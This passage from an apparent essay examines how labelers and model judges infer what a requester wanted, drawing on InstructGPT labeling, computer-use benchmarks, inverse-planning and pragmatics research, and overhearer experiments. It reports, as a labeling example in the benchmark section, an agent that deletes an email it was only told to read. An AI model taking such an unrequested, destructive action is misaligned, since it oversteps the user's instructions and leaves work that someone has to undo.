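The InstructGPT labelers, also in 2022, judged text instead of video. They saw a customer's prompt and several candidate responses, but didn't know what the customer did with the answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer the customer's intent, which was not always stated as an instruction. A prompt could ask for a story about a wise frog, give two sample frog stories and leave the model to write another, or begin a story for the model to continue. Labelers also had to consider implicit wishes, such as wanting a truthful answer.

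Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt to provide training data for the reward model. On a separate form, they rated a response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the response failed to follow the correct instruction and whether it satisfied any constraint in the instruction. They could therefore record on the form that a response was well written but answered the wrong request. The rankings combined such considerations into a single order.

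When labeling training data, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could therefore favor a response to a harmful request in training and mark it down in evaluation, even if they all understood the request the same way.

Ouyang and colleagues also stopped asking labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use it. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. Labelers could answer these mostly from the text, without working out what the customer wanted it for.

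Letting labelers skip very unclear prompts is sensible, but it removes the cases where they are most likely to misjudge intent. The agreement rates for the training labelers and for a separate group who hadn't taken the screening test (77.3%) therefore cover only prompts that labelers thought they understood well enough to judge.

### Stricter rules for computer use

Recent projects on computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, give annotators much more explicit definitions of success. In *CUARewardBench*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on 272 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's screenshots, reasoning and actions. Annotators checked whether the computer's final state matched what the instruction specified and whether the agent had caused unintended changes that someone would need to correct. Harmless extra clicks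 didn't count against the agent.

The annotators also labeled 346 individual steps. A step was correct if it raised the probability of eventual success and incorrect if it lowered that probability. These labels resemble progress and regression in the Playhouse, but annotators labeled only the steps that mattered most. They largely left out redundant steps, which are hard to identify reliably and do less harm than incorrect ones.

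Even an explicit definition leaves room for doubt about what the user wanted. In one task, an agent was told to "enlarge the text on my screen" and magnified the entire screen. A model judge accepted this. *CUARewardBench* classifies the judge's verdict as an error, attributing it to a lack of knowledge that Ubuntu has separate settings for text size and magnification. That classification is right if the user wanted bigger text and an otherwise unchanged screen. But a user who just couldn't read a menu might have been happy with the result, and the screenshots don't show which the user wanted.

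In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such doubts in advance. Annotators wrote about 1,500 candidate instructions for tasks on the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Other annotators then rejected any that were ambiguous, impossible to answer or unsupported by the software, which left about 800. Three annotators independently judged each of the 1,128 usable runs. They reviewed every screenshot, thought and action, and had to write down their reasons. Unanimous verdicts were final, and two senior reviewers discussed the remaining runs and decided them together.

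All three annotators agreed on 75% of runs, and the average agreement between pairs was 83.3%. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two possible verdicts, chance disagreement is at most about one half, so a pairwise disagreement of 16.7% gives an ordinary alpha of no more than about 0.67. The calibrated figure therefore may not be comparable with alphas from other projects. The reviewers also mostly examined cases where annotators had split, which is a more serious problem for judging intent. If all three annotators had misread an instruction the same way, their verdict would usually have gone unchecked.

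The annotators also had to mark a run as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or verify its answer through the environment, even when the answer was correct. For example, if someone asks when a museum closes and the agent gives the correct time from memory, the run fails, although the person has the information they wanted. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because a user can't easily tell a lucky guess from a verified answer. But it means the label partly measures the developer's policy, as in Coyne's extension model, where annotators apply the designers' standards.

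The two benchmarks can also label the same behavior differently. Suppose an agent is told to read an email, and it reads the email and then deletes it. In *CUARewardBench*, this is a failure, because someone would have to restore the email. In *OSReward*, it can be a success with a rating of 0 on a separate "alignment" scale, which records whether the agent stayed within what the user asked for. *OSReward*'s approach preserves more information, but model judges rate alignment poorly. The best of them, GPT-5.5, scored 58.7%, while giving every run the same rating would score 50%. Sun and colleagues suggest that it is harder to tell from a record whether actions served the instruction than whether steps were wasted.

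### What judges can see and how they can answer

| Protocol | What the judge sees | What the judge doesn't see | Is "ambiguous" an allowed answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playhouse marks | Video from the solver's viewpoint, with dialogue | The setter's view of the room | No, though raters can leave a moment unmarked |
| Standardised Test Suite | Video of the replayed context and the agent's continuation | Any reaction from the setter, who does nothing after the agent takes over | No |
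| InstructGPT | The prompt and several responses | The customer's situation and use of the response | No, though labelers can skip a very unclear prompt |
| *CUARewardBench* | The instruction and the recorded run | Anything missing from the recording, such as the size of a compressed file | No, the label is success or failure |
| *OSReward*, human annotators | The instruction and every screenshot, thought and action | Any verdict from a real user | No, though reviewers can discard a run |
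| *OSReward*, model judges | The instruction, the last five screenshots and the full text history | Earlier screenshots | No |

These alternatives to an "ambiguous" label affect the data differently. An unmarked moment in the Playhouse counts as evidence that nothing changed, while a skipped prompt produces no label. The Standardised Test Suite required a verdict, so uncertainty about the request could be recorded as an ordinary failure. The reviewers in *OSReward* discarded 109 runs, about 10% of those annotators had judged, because the runs had quality problems and the reviewers didn't want to force a label. Those problems may not have involved unclear intent, since the team had already tried to remove ambiguous instructions.

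Removing them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy and works well for testing whether a judge can recognize a completed task. But high accuracy on the benchmark then doesn't show how the judge would handle a request like "put the mug near me".

In *CUARewardBench*, human annotators had to choose between success and failure, but one group of model judges could decline to answer. Lin and colleagues combined three model-prompt pairings and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. Their published rates imply that the group judged 178 of the 272 trajectories, got 163 of those right (about 92%), and declined to judge the other 94. The best single pairing judged every trajectory and was right 82% of the time. A split vote doesn't show whether the instruction was ambiguous or the screenshots were hard to read.

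## How people infer a goal from words and actions

A judge who must answer yes or no has to settle on one interpretation of the request, even if only implicitly. Cognitive scientists have studied how people infer goals, mostly by showing them a character in a small animated world and asking what it is trying to reach. Their leading explanation is that people consider which goals someone might have and how a person with each goal would probably speak and act, then favor the goal that best fits what they heard and saw.

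### Working backwards from actions

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning goes from actions back to a goal. The observer starts with a prior, meaning how likely each goal is before anyone has moved. The observer also assumes that the actor is noisily rational, which means that the actor usually takes an efficient route but sometimes chooses badly:

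$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}.$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is the current state of the world, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the expected cost of reaching goal $g$ if the actor starts with $a$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the actor picks the action with the highest $Q_g(s,a)$. If $\beta = 0$, the actor chooses at random. If $\beta = 1$ and one of two routes is two steps longer than the other, the actor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to take the shorter one.

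Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients. With $E$ for the environment, such as the walls and the possible destinations,

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}, E) \propto P(a_{1:t} \mid g, E)\, P(g \mid E).$$

The observer works out the right-hand side for each goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched clips of "aliens" moving through a maze toward one of three marked destinations, and rated how likely each destination was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap. When an alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated the destination just beyond the gap as less likely. The same path lowered that rating much less when the wall was solid, because there was no shortcut to ignore.

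The best version of the model allowed aliens to change goals along the way, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. But a crude rule based only on the alien's latest move reached 0.96. Their predictions differed mainly in clips where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not, and in those clips people used the whole path. These few clips are much better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlation.

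The second experiment is closer to labeling a recording. Another 16 people watched a whole path and then said what the alien had in mind at an earlier moment. The changing-goals version again did best, at 0.95, while a version with one fixed goal scored only 0.57. People seemed more willing to conclude that an alien had changed its mind when they looked back than when they judged the path as it unfolded. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the researchers told this group that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

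In the third experiment, 23 people predicted where an alien would go next after seeing one or more of its earlier trips. If it kept detouring through the same spot, they inferred that it meant to visit that spot. A version of the model with intermediate goals fitted these predictions closely (0.96), but the single-goal version didn't fit them at all (−0.03). No single prior explained all three experiments, so people seem to consider different kinds of goals in different tasks.

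### What a choice of words reveals

Speaking is also an action, and a listener can ask why the speaker chose these words over others. The rational speech act framework applies the same backwards reasoning to this choice. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain it with the example of a speaker who wants to use a single word to pick out one object from a blue square, a blue circle and a green square.

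The account starts with an imaginary literal listener $L_0$, who knows only what words mean. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the two blue objects probability 0.5 each. The speaker $S_1$ anticipates this and prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object $o$ at little cost:

$$S_1(u \mid o) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L_0(o \mid u) - C(u)]\big),$$

where $C(u)$ is the effort of saying $u$ and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the best word. Finally, the pragmatic listener $L_1$ reasons about the speaker:

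$$L_1(o \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid o)\, P(o).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and equal costs, a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" a third of the time, because "circle" identifies it for certain and "blue" has only an even chance of working. No word identifies the blue square for certain, so a speaker who means it says "blue" half the time. A listener who hears "blue" and has no prior preference should therefore assign a probability of 0.6 to the square and 0.4 to the circle.

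A listener's prior beliefs can reverse this inference. In the example, a listener who already thought the circle was more than 1.5 times as likely as the blue square would still favor the circle after hearing "blue". More generally, listeners with different priors can interpret the same utterance differently (*Must AI Spell It Out?*, 2026). Two judges can therefore disagree about a request even if both know the language perfectly and reason correctly.

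The same reasoning applies to the mug. Suppose the instructor could say either "near me" or "where I can reach it". The longer phrase fits only the "within reach" goal, while "near me" fits both. If the phrases took equal effort, an instructor who wanted the mug within reach would say "near me" a third of the time. If the extra effort halved the appeal of the longer phrase, they would say "near me" half the time. An instructor who only wanted the mug in their part of the room would say "near me" every time. "Near me" is therefore evidence for the looser reading, but it is weaker evidence when the precise phrase takes more effort to say.

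This inference depends on the judge thinking of the phrase the instructor didn't use, and on the instructor having chosen their words with some care. According to *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), researchers have applied the framework extensively in controlled experiments but have only begun to apply it to natural conversation. Some later versions let the listener infer the threshold for a word like "tall" along with the message, which a judge would also have to do for "near". Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe others in which the listener also reasons about the speaker's goals and use of words. These can account for vagueness, hyperbole and irony.

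### An observer watching an instructor and an assistant

Most of this research involves a single actor or speaker. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied a setting much closer to third-party labeling, in which an outsider hears an instruction and watches two parties act on it.

The setting is a grid with colored gems, keys and locked doors. A human character, the instructor, wants one of four gems. A robot assistant can fetch keys, hand them over and open doors of the matching color, but can't pick up gems. The instructor gives one instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", and then both characters move. The observer has to work out which gem the instructor wants.

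The robot doesn't know the goal at first, so in a complete model of this scene the observer would have to track what the instructor wants, what the robot believes the instructor wants, and how the robot formed that belief. Ying and colleagues avoid this complexity by treating the pair as one agent with a shared goal $g$ and a joint plan $\pi_g$. They admit that this is peculiar, because two parties who already shared a plan would have no need to talk about it. They defend it as an approximation that takes little computation and that observers might plausibly use.

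Let $a^{I}_i$ and $a^{A}_i$ be the actions of the instructor and the assistant at step $i$, and let $m$ record whether the instructor said anything. The observer's probability for each goal after $t$ steps is

$$P(g \mid u, m, a^{I}_{1:t}, a^{A}_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\; P(u, m \mid \pi_g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a^{I}_i \mid \pi_g)\, P(a^{A}_i \mid \pi_g).$$

The prior $P(g)$ gives each gem a probability of 1/4. The action terms come from applying the noisily rational rule described above to the pair. To calculate the probability of the words, the model finds the best joint plan for each gem and picks out the steps the robot must perform, such as opening a door. It sets the probability that the instructor mentions these steps at 0.95. A version of GPT-3 then supplies the probability of the exact wording.

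In one episode, the instructor can walk straight to the green gem, but the other three gems are behind locked doors. The red gem is closer to the red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to the blue door. A request to open the blue door therefore suggests that the instructor wants the yellow or blue gem. Both the model and the participants favored these two gems after the request, but they needed the later movements to determine which one was the goal.

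Ying and colleagues recruited 120 people and showed half of them animations with instructions and the other half only the animations. Each person judged 10 of the 20 episodes, pausing at several points to select every gem that seemed a likely goal. The model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgments at 0.96 with instructions and 0.93 without them. When the researchers hid the instructions from the model but not from the people, the correlation fell to 0.87, so people were using the instructions.

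The 0.96 correlation measures how closely the model resembles people, not how often people are right. It could have been just as high if both had confidently picked the same wrong gem every time. Ying and colleagues report accuracy separately, as the average probability assigned to the true goal.

| | Before anyone moves | Midway | At the last pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
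| People, without the instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without the instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Random guessing among four gems would score 0.25. With the instruction alone, people scored about 0.51, roughly what they would get by ruling out two gems and guessing between the others. They became nearly certain only after watching most of the episode. They performed well, but much of the late improvement probably came from seeing the instructor walk toward the gem. A judge rarely gets such direct evidence when the instructor stays seated.

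The "true goal" in each episode was the gem the researchers had chosen. They also wrote the instruction and created action sequences that led to that gem. No real person wanted the gem, and the robot never misunderstood the request. By design, the assumption that the instructor and robot shared a goal was correct in every episode.

### The mug in numbers

That assumption is a problem when the observer must judge whether the agent succeeded. Suppose that before hearing the request, a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to the goal "within reach" and 0.4 to "in my part of the room". The judge thinks an instructor would say "near me" with probability 0.2 under the first goal and 0.4 under the second. (These numbers are invented, but their two-to-one ratio matches the calculation above in which the precise phrase took more effort.) The agent then leaves the mug three metres away.

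| | "Within reach" | "In my part of the room" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the words | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Prior × words | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Judge's belief after the words | 43% | 57% |
| Probability of the placement, if the agent shares the goal | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Prior × words × placement | 0.012 | 0.096 |
| Judge's belief after the placement | 11% | 89% |

Given the words alone, the second reading has a probability of $0.16/0.28$, or 57%. If the judge also treats the placement as evidence, the probability rises to $0.096/0.108$, or 89%. These are also the judge's probabilities that the agent succeeded, because the placement succeeds only on the second reading. Treating the placement as evidence therefore makes the judge much more confident of success, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the instructor.

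The reasoning is circular because the figures 0.1 and 0.6 describe an agent that knows what the instructor wants and tries to deliver it, and the judge has to decide whether this agent did so. If the agent had only the words to go on, it would have left the mug in the same place whichever goal the instructor had. The two placement probabilities would then be equal, and the answer would stay at 57%.

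In this example the judge would probably mark success whether or not the placement is counted as evidence, but counting it makes the judge too confident. With slightly different numbers, it would also change the verdict. Suppose instructors with either goal were equally likely to say "near me". The words would then leave the probability of the second reading at 40%, and the judge should lean toward failure. Counting the placement as evidence would raise that probability to $0.24/0.30$, or 80%, and lead the judge to mark success instead.

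A judge who assumes that the agent shares the instructor's goal will find the agent's behavior more probable under goals it achieves than under goals it misses. When the behavior succeeds under some plausible readings of the instruction but not others, this assumption biases the judge toward a reading under which the agent succeeded.

Ying and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use their model to infer the instructor's goal, but they add in a footnote that it should leave out its own actions. Otherwise, an assistant that had guessed wrong could take its own mistake as confirmation. An outside judge who counts the agent's actions as evidence of the instructor's goal makes the same error.

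We can't tell from this experiment how often judges do this. Ying and colleagues asked participants for the team's goal, which invited them to assume there was one, and never asked whether the robot had done what the instructor wanted.

### When the agent's behavior is legitimate evidence

An agent sometimes knows things about the instructor that the judge doesn't. It may have worked for the same person for months, or seen them point at the far table before the recording began. The judge can then learn about $g$ from the agent's choice of table, just as we might learn a stranger's taste in coffee by watching their regular barista.

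How much the judge should learn depends on how likely the agent is to have this knowledge. Let $w$ be the probability that it knows the goal and acts on it. Otherwise it acts on a guess that doesn't vary with the true goal. Then

$$P(\tau \mid g) = w\,P_{\text{informed}}(\tau \mid g) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{guess}}(\tau).$$

Suppose an informed agent still leaves the mug three metres away with probability 0.1 under the first reading and 0.6 under the second, while a guessing agent does so with probability 0.4 under either. If $w = 0.5$, the placement has probability 0.25 under the first reading and 0.5 under the second, so the judge's belief in the second reading rises from 57% to 73%. That belief stays at 57% if $w = 0$ and rises to 89% if $w = 1$.

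The judge needs evidence for $w$ other than the placement itself. A log showing that the agent had access to earlier conversations would help, as would a record of how often its past choices satisfied this instructor. Reading those conversations directly would be better still, but the judge shouldn't then count the agent's response to them as separate evidence. If the agent read the same sentence as the judge and had no other information, $w$ should be zero, however capable the agent is.

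The instructor's own behavior, such as stretching for the mug, doesn't raise this problem, and the judge can safely apply inverse planning to it.

Another approach is to stop assuming a shared goal. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people infer that one character is helping or hindering another, such as when the other is trying to get up a hill. The observer infers how the characters' aims are related. A judge could likewise use the instructor's words and actions to estimate what the instructor wanted, use the agent's actions to estimate what the agent was trying to do, and compare the two. But an agent that misunderstands is trying to help while pursuing the wrong outcome. To represent such an agent properly, the observer also has to model what it believes about the instructor, a complication that Ying and colleagues avoided.

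### Goals behind mistakes and failures

People can recognize when someone has failed to reach a goal, so they must not infer goals from outcomes alone. Even 18-month-old infants will offer help to an adult whose plan has gone wrong. Simple inverse planning handles such cases badly because it assumes that the actor knows the best plan and that every mistake is a random deviation from it.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an actor who plans a few steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again. How far the actor searches varies at random, and the search can go wrong. The observer considers many combinations of goal and partial plan and drops those that don't fit each new movement. In one example, a character wants the blue gem and uses its only key on the first of two doors, when it should have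 collected two more keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but the observer still infers that the blue gem is the goal, because a short-sighted actor who wanted it might well have done this.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of model's inferences with people's and added two more kinds of mistake. An actor may execute a step wrongly, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place, or may temporarily confuse the goal with something similar. In one task, a character stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people inferred that it wanted to spell "pear". A simpler model that allowed only random slips assigned higher probability to words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from "paer".

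The full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87 for the gem mazes and 0.86 for the blocks. A simpler model did slightly better on the maze clips that contained only execution errors. Both samples were small, with 18 people in the first analysis and 27 in the second.

Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants whether the character had made a mistake. Participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the mazes and 70% in the block task, but correctly identified execution errors only 20% of the time. The researchers conclude that people don't need to recognize a mistake consciously to infer the goal accurately. For labeling, this suggests that a judge's written explanation of what went wrong may be less reliable than the judge's sense of the actor's goal.

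These results help a judge see what the agent was trying to do. A judge might correctly conclude that the agent was trying to put the mug in the instructor's hand and dropped it on the way, but that doesn't show whether the instructor wanted it there. Instructors also make mistakes, such as saying "mug" when they mean the glass. Ying and colleagues list this as a gap in their model, which assumes that speakers describe the best plan and leave out nothing important.

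### A preference for predictable plans

To decide whether an action fits a goal, an observer has to compare it with the other ways of reaching that goal. When there are many, people seem to consider only the obvious ones. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) illustrates this with a robot that has to collect three parts to make a key for either an orange or a green door. In one layout, the robot's path looks like a natural start on the orange key, but there is a shorter way to collect the orange parts. A perfect observer would therefore infer that the robot wants the green door. People often answer orange, apparently because they don't notice the shorter route.

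Nakahashi and Yamada tested how people infer a goal from actions. They had 47 people watch a character collect parts and rate four products it might be making. A model biased toward plans that are easy to predict had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning also matched people's ratings less well when the character had more parts left to collect. But the researchers used only nine tasks and designed them so that the two models would disagree, so the gap between the models is probably smaller in ordinary situations.

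Most participants showed a strong bias toward predictable plans, while a few came close to full inverse planning. Two judges with the same evidence and priors could therefore disagree because one thought of an alternative that the other missed. Judges may also differ in which alternative wordings they think of. A judge who doesn't think of "where I can reach it" won't see that the instructor chose "near me" instead.

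### Goals that nobody listed

In the studies above, researchers usually told participants the possible goals, but a judge has no such list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) examines this harder problem using lettered blocks. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which allowed between 145 and 807 words depending on the episode.

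Their model first uses surface cues to suggest a few candidate goals, then uses inverse planning to remove those that would make the actor's moves irrational. For example, an observer who sees "i" placed on top of "nk" may think of "pink". If the actor then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would have kept the "p" free.

The researchers compared the model's guesses with those of 100 people, using a measure of overlap that equals 1 when two sets of guesses are identical. The best version, which kept only two candidates at a time, scored 0.35. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and guessing from surface cues alone scored at most 0.32. These gaps are small, but the ceiling is also low, since random halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44. The stronger evidence comes from episodes where surface cues suggested words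 that the character's moves made irrational. In those episodes, people did considerably better than surface cues alone would allow.

People were also slow to give up a good first guess. In some episodes, the early moves seemed to spell one word but were preparation for another, and participants kept favoring words like "atom" and "custom" after an ideal observer would have dropped them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 139 of 800 responses because the participant added guesses but never removed any. They assumed these people had misunderstood the instructions, which may be right, but judges can misunderstand instructions too.

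The main risk for a judge is never considering the right goal. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the later evidence. Suppose the instructor is sketching the mug and wants it in plain view. A mug three metres away might then be ideal, and one at the instructor's elbow might be too close to draw. A judge who considers only "within reach" and "in my part of the room" will miss this goal, however carefully they weigh the two.

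### When the judge sees only a snapshot or a description

Some judges don't see the actions and may get only a final screenshot or a written log. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models how people infer a goal from a single image. In the model, the observer imagines paths that could have led to the scene and could continue from it, and favors goals for which those paths are efficient. For instance, if a character stands next to a green key, people infer that it wants the gem behind the green door. A photograph of the finished mug episode, however, shows where the agent put the mug. A judge who infers the instructor's goal from that position repeats the circular reasoning above, with even less evidence to correct it.

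Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, gave people written descriptions of a game-show contestant collecting keys and asked which trophy the contestant wanted. Their model used a language model to translate the descriptions into code, then inverse planning to infer the trophy. It predicted people's answers better than language models did when they answered directly. The researchers recruited 46 people but excluded six who disagreed with the majority about the most likely trophy in at least five of seven stories. This may have removed careless participants, but it also means that the model's fit partly reflects agreement with majority opinion, which may be wrong about a particular instructor.

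### What the small worlds leave out

Researchers can calculate what an ideal observer would conclude about mazes and blocks because these settings remove much of what makes real requests hard to judge. A character either reaches a gem or doesn't, so the observer never has to decide something like whether three metres counts as near. The observer usually sees the whole layout, knows the rules and can assume that the character knows them too. Baker and colleagues' mazes, for example, don't allow for a character with false beliefs about the world. Effort is also easy to measure as a number of steps, whereas a judge of a request made in a living room doesn't know how much trouble it is for that instructor to stand up.

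The characters have no past, so the observer can't be missing common ground from an instructor and agent's earlier conversations. The observer also has no stake in which gem the character should want, and so has little preference to project onto the instructor. Baker and colleagues point out that people may infer goals by simulating what they themselves would do, instead of applying a general theory of rational action. The two methods give much the same answer in a maze, because almost everyone would take the shortest path, but they could differ on where to put a mug.

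Doing nothing is also hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues noticed informally that their model's inferences could shift when the human character stood idle for a few extra steps, since an efficient actor wouldn't waste time. The instructor who asked for the mug may sit still for the whole recording because they are satisfied, are waiting for the agent to finish, or can't get up.

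## What someone outside a conversation fails to understand

The characters in those mazes had never spoken to each other before, but instructors and agents often have. Common ground is what a speaker and an addressee both know and know that they share. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, which people update moment by moment as they talk. If the agent has read in a file that the instructor has a bad back, but the instructor doesn't know the agent has read it, the bad back isn't common ground, so the instructor can't assume the agent knows about it when choosing words.

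*Do You Know What I Know?* summarizes the roles of several kinds of listener that Clark and Carlson (1982) distinguished. The addressee is the person the speaker is talking to. A side participant belongs to the conversation but isn't being addressed at that moment, like a third friend at the table. Side participants share responsibility for following what is said, so the speaker can assume that they build up the same common ground as the addressee. An overhearer, such as a judge watching a recording, hears the words but has no part in the conversation. According to *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), overhearers whose presence nobody has noticed can only guess at what the speakers mean.

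### Speech made for one listener

Speakers choose their words for particular listeners, and those listeners rely on this when interpreting what is said. Clark and Murphy (1982) called this audience design in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*. An addressee can often settle on one reading only by assuming that the speaker chose the words so that this addressee could work out the intended meaning.

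Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how pairs settle on names for things, using tangrams, abstract figures with no ordinary names. A director described 12 of them so that a matcher, who couldn't see the director's cards, could put an identical set in the same order. They did this six times, with the figures in a different order each time. One director first described a figure as looking like someone trying to climb stairs, and the pair needed 54 words and six turns to identify it. By the third round the description was "the person climbing the stairs", and by the sixth it was "stair climber". The short name worked because the pair had already agreed how to see the figure.

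*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a later experiment in which the director got a new partner after six rounds. The director knew which of four ways the new partner had spent those rounds. The table shows how directors spoke in their first round with the new partner. Definite wording means phrases like "the stair climber" or "stair climber", not "someone climbing stairs".

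| Where the new partner had been | Director's words per figure | Seconds for the round | Share of figures introduced with definite wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, as a silent side participant | 15 | 70 | 86% |
| In another room, seeing the director's figures and hearing everything on a monitor | 23 | 128 | 50% |
| In the same room, hearing everything but not seeing the figures | 46 | 217 | 18% |
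| Elsewhere, doing something unrelated | 30 | 196 | 10% |

Directors had got down to about 8 to 11 words per figure with their original partners, but they went back to long descriptions for people who had heard every word without seeing the figures. They also trusted the person watching on a monitor less than the side participant, although both had seen and heard the same things. Each condition had only eight groups, and the results measure what speakers expected listeners to understand, not what listeners understood. The results still show how closely the wording of a request can depend on who it is for.

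This matters when a judge infers a goal from the instructor's choice of words. Suppose that last week the instructor told the agent that "near me" always means "where I can reach it". The instructor might now say "near me" with probability 0.8 when they want the mug within reach, and 0.05 when they only want it in their part of the room. With the same prior as before, 0.6 for "within reach", hearing "near me" raises the probability of that goal to $0.48/0.50$, or 96%. A judge who doesn't know about last week reasons correctly but from a wrong estimate of how this instructor talks to this agent, so they put the probability at 43% and lean toward marking a mug three metres away as a success.

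Psychologists disagree about how deliberate this tailoring is. *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006) describes a rival account by Pickering and Garrod, in which partners mostly adopt each other's wording automatically and understand each other easily as a side effect. The outsider has much the same problem on either account, because they took no part in developing the shared wording.

### Schober and Clark's overhearers

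The best-known test of what outsiders miss is Schober and Clark's *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). A director again described tangrams to a matcher over several rounds, and the matcher could interrupt, ask for more detail or suggest a different description. Overhearers tried to put their own set of figures in the same order but couldn't speak to the pair. Some listened from the first round, and others started with a recording of the third.

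*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results. Matchers placed the figures almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word from the start got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round got only 68% to 73% right, even when they could stop and restart the tape.

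A matcher can keep the director talking about a figure until the matcher is sure which one it is. An overhearer may recognize it early and have to wait, recognize it late and miss the start of the next description, or never recognize it. If the director sees a chicken in the figure and the matcher sees an ice skater, they only need to settle on a way of seeing it that works for the two of them, and it may mean nothing to the overhearer.

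### Missing history and no chance to ask

Outsiders could do worse because they missed earlier talk or because they couldn't take part. Missed talk can't explain why overhearers who listened from the beginning did worse than the matchers. They started with the same relevant background as the matchers, yet fell about 20 percentage points short of them in the first round and about 10 points short in the fourth.

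The late starters had also missed two rounds in which the pair worked out their short names. By the fourth round they were roughly 20 points behind the overhearers who had been there throughout. Some of this gap could come from lack of practice with the figures. But the other overhearers had no more practice in their own first round, and they still scored about 80%, at least 7 points or so higher than the late starters did when they were new to the figures. The most likely cause of that difference is the talk the late starters missed. These are rough comparisons between group averages, but they suggest that both losses matter.

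Falling behind doesn't seem to be the main reason overhearers did worse, since Catchpole reports that being able to stop and start the tape gave them no apparent benefit. Catchpole adds that doing so may have been distracting enough to cancel out any advantage.

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, removed interaction but let listeners hear the instructions from the start. Directors told builders how to assemble ten Lego models. In 28 pairs they worked together, while in another ten the director recorded the instructions, knowing that a builder would use them later. Builders using the recordings could rewind as often as they liked, but they still made many more errors than those who worked with a director in person. They couldn't ask questions, and the director couldn't see them going wrong. When directors could see the builder's workspace,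 builders held up blocks or poised them over the model, and directors often changed a sentence halfway through in response.

Later work mostly supports the disadvantage of overhearing. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* cites a 2007 analysis of multi-party conversations by Eshghi and Healey, in which overhearers understood less than side participants, who understood about as much as addressees. An older experiment by Kraut, Lewis and Swezey (1982) found that addressees also did better than overhearers after hearing someone describe a film. But Catchpole points out a flaw in how the experiment tested the effect of feedback. The researchers didn't tell the speaker when they muted the addressee's microphone, so the speaker could have taken the silence for either confusion or full understanding.

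Fox Tree (1999) found that overhearers identified tangrams more accurately after listening to a dialogue than after a monologue, and Catchpole replicated this. One possible reason is that the addressee sometimes asks what the overhearer would have asked. A recording in which the agent asks "Do you want it where you can reach it?" and gets an answer is therefore easier to judge than one with a single request and no reply.

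The size of the gap in these experiments probably doesn't carry over to everyday requests. Researchers use tangrams because people have to invent names for them, while everyday objects such as mugs already have familiar names. Even with tangrams, overhearers who heard everything were right most of the time. We should expect outsiders to misunderstand more often when a request depends on a private name or an earlier agreement, such as "the usual place", than when it uses ordinary words with their ordinary meanings.

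### What a fuller transcript can restore

A judge usually has the same disadvantages as an overhearer who arrives late. The recording may start after the instructor and agent have already talked, or it may show the room only from the agent's side, as it did for the Playhouse raters. The judge also can't interrupt either party. A longer transcript reduces some of these disadvantages.

| What the judge lacks | Would a fuller transcript supply it? |
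|---|---|
| Earlier talk between the instructor and the agent | Yes, if it goes back far enough |
| Private names and meanings | Yes, if the pair settled them in words |
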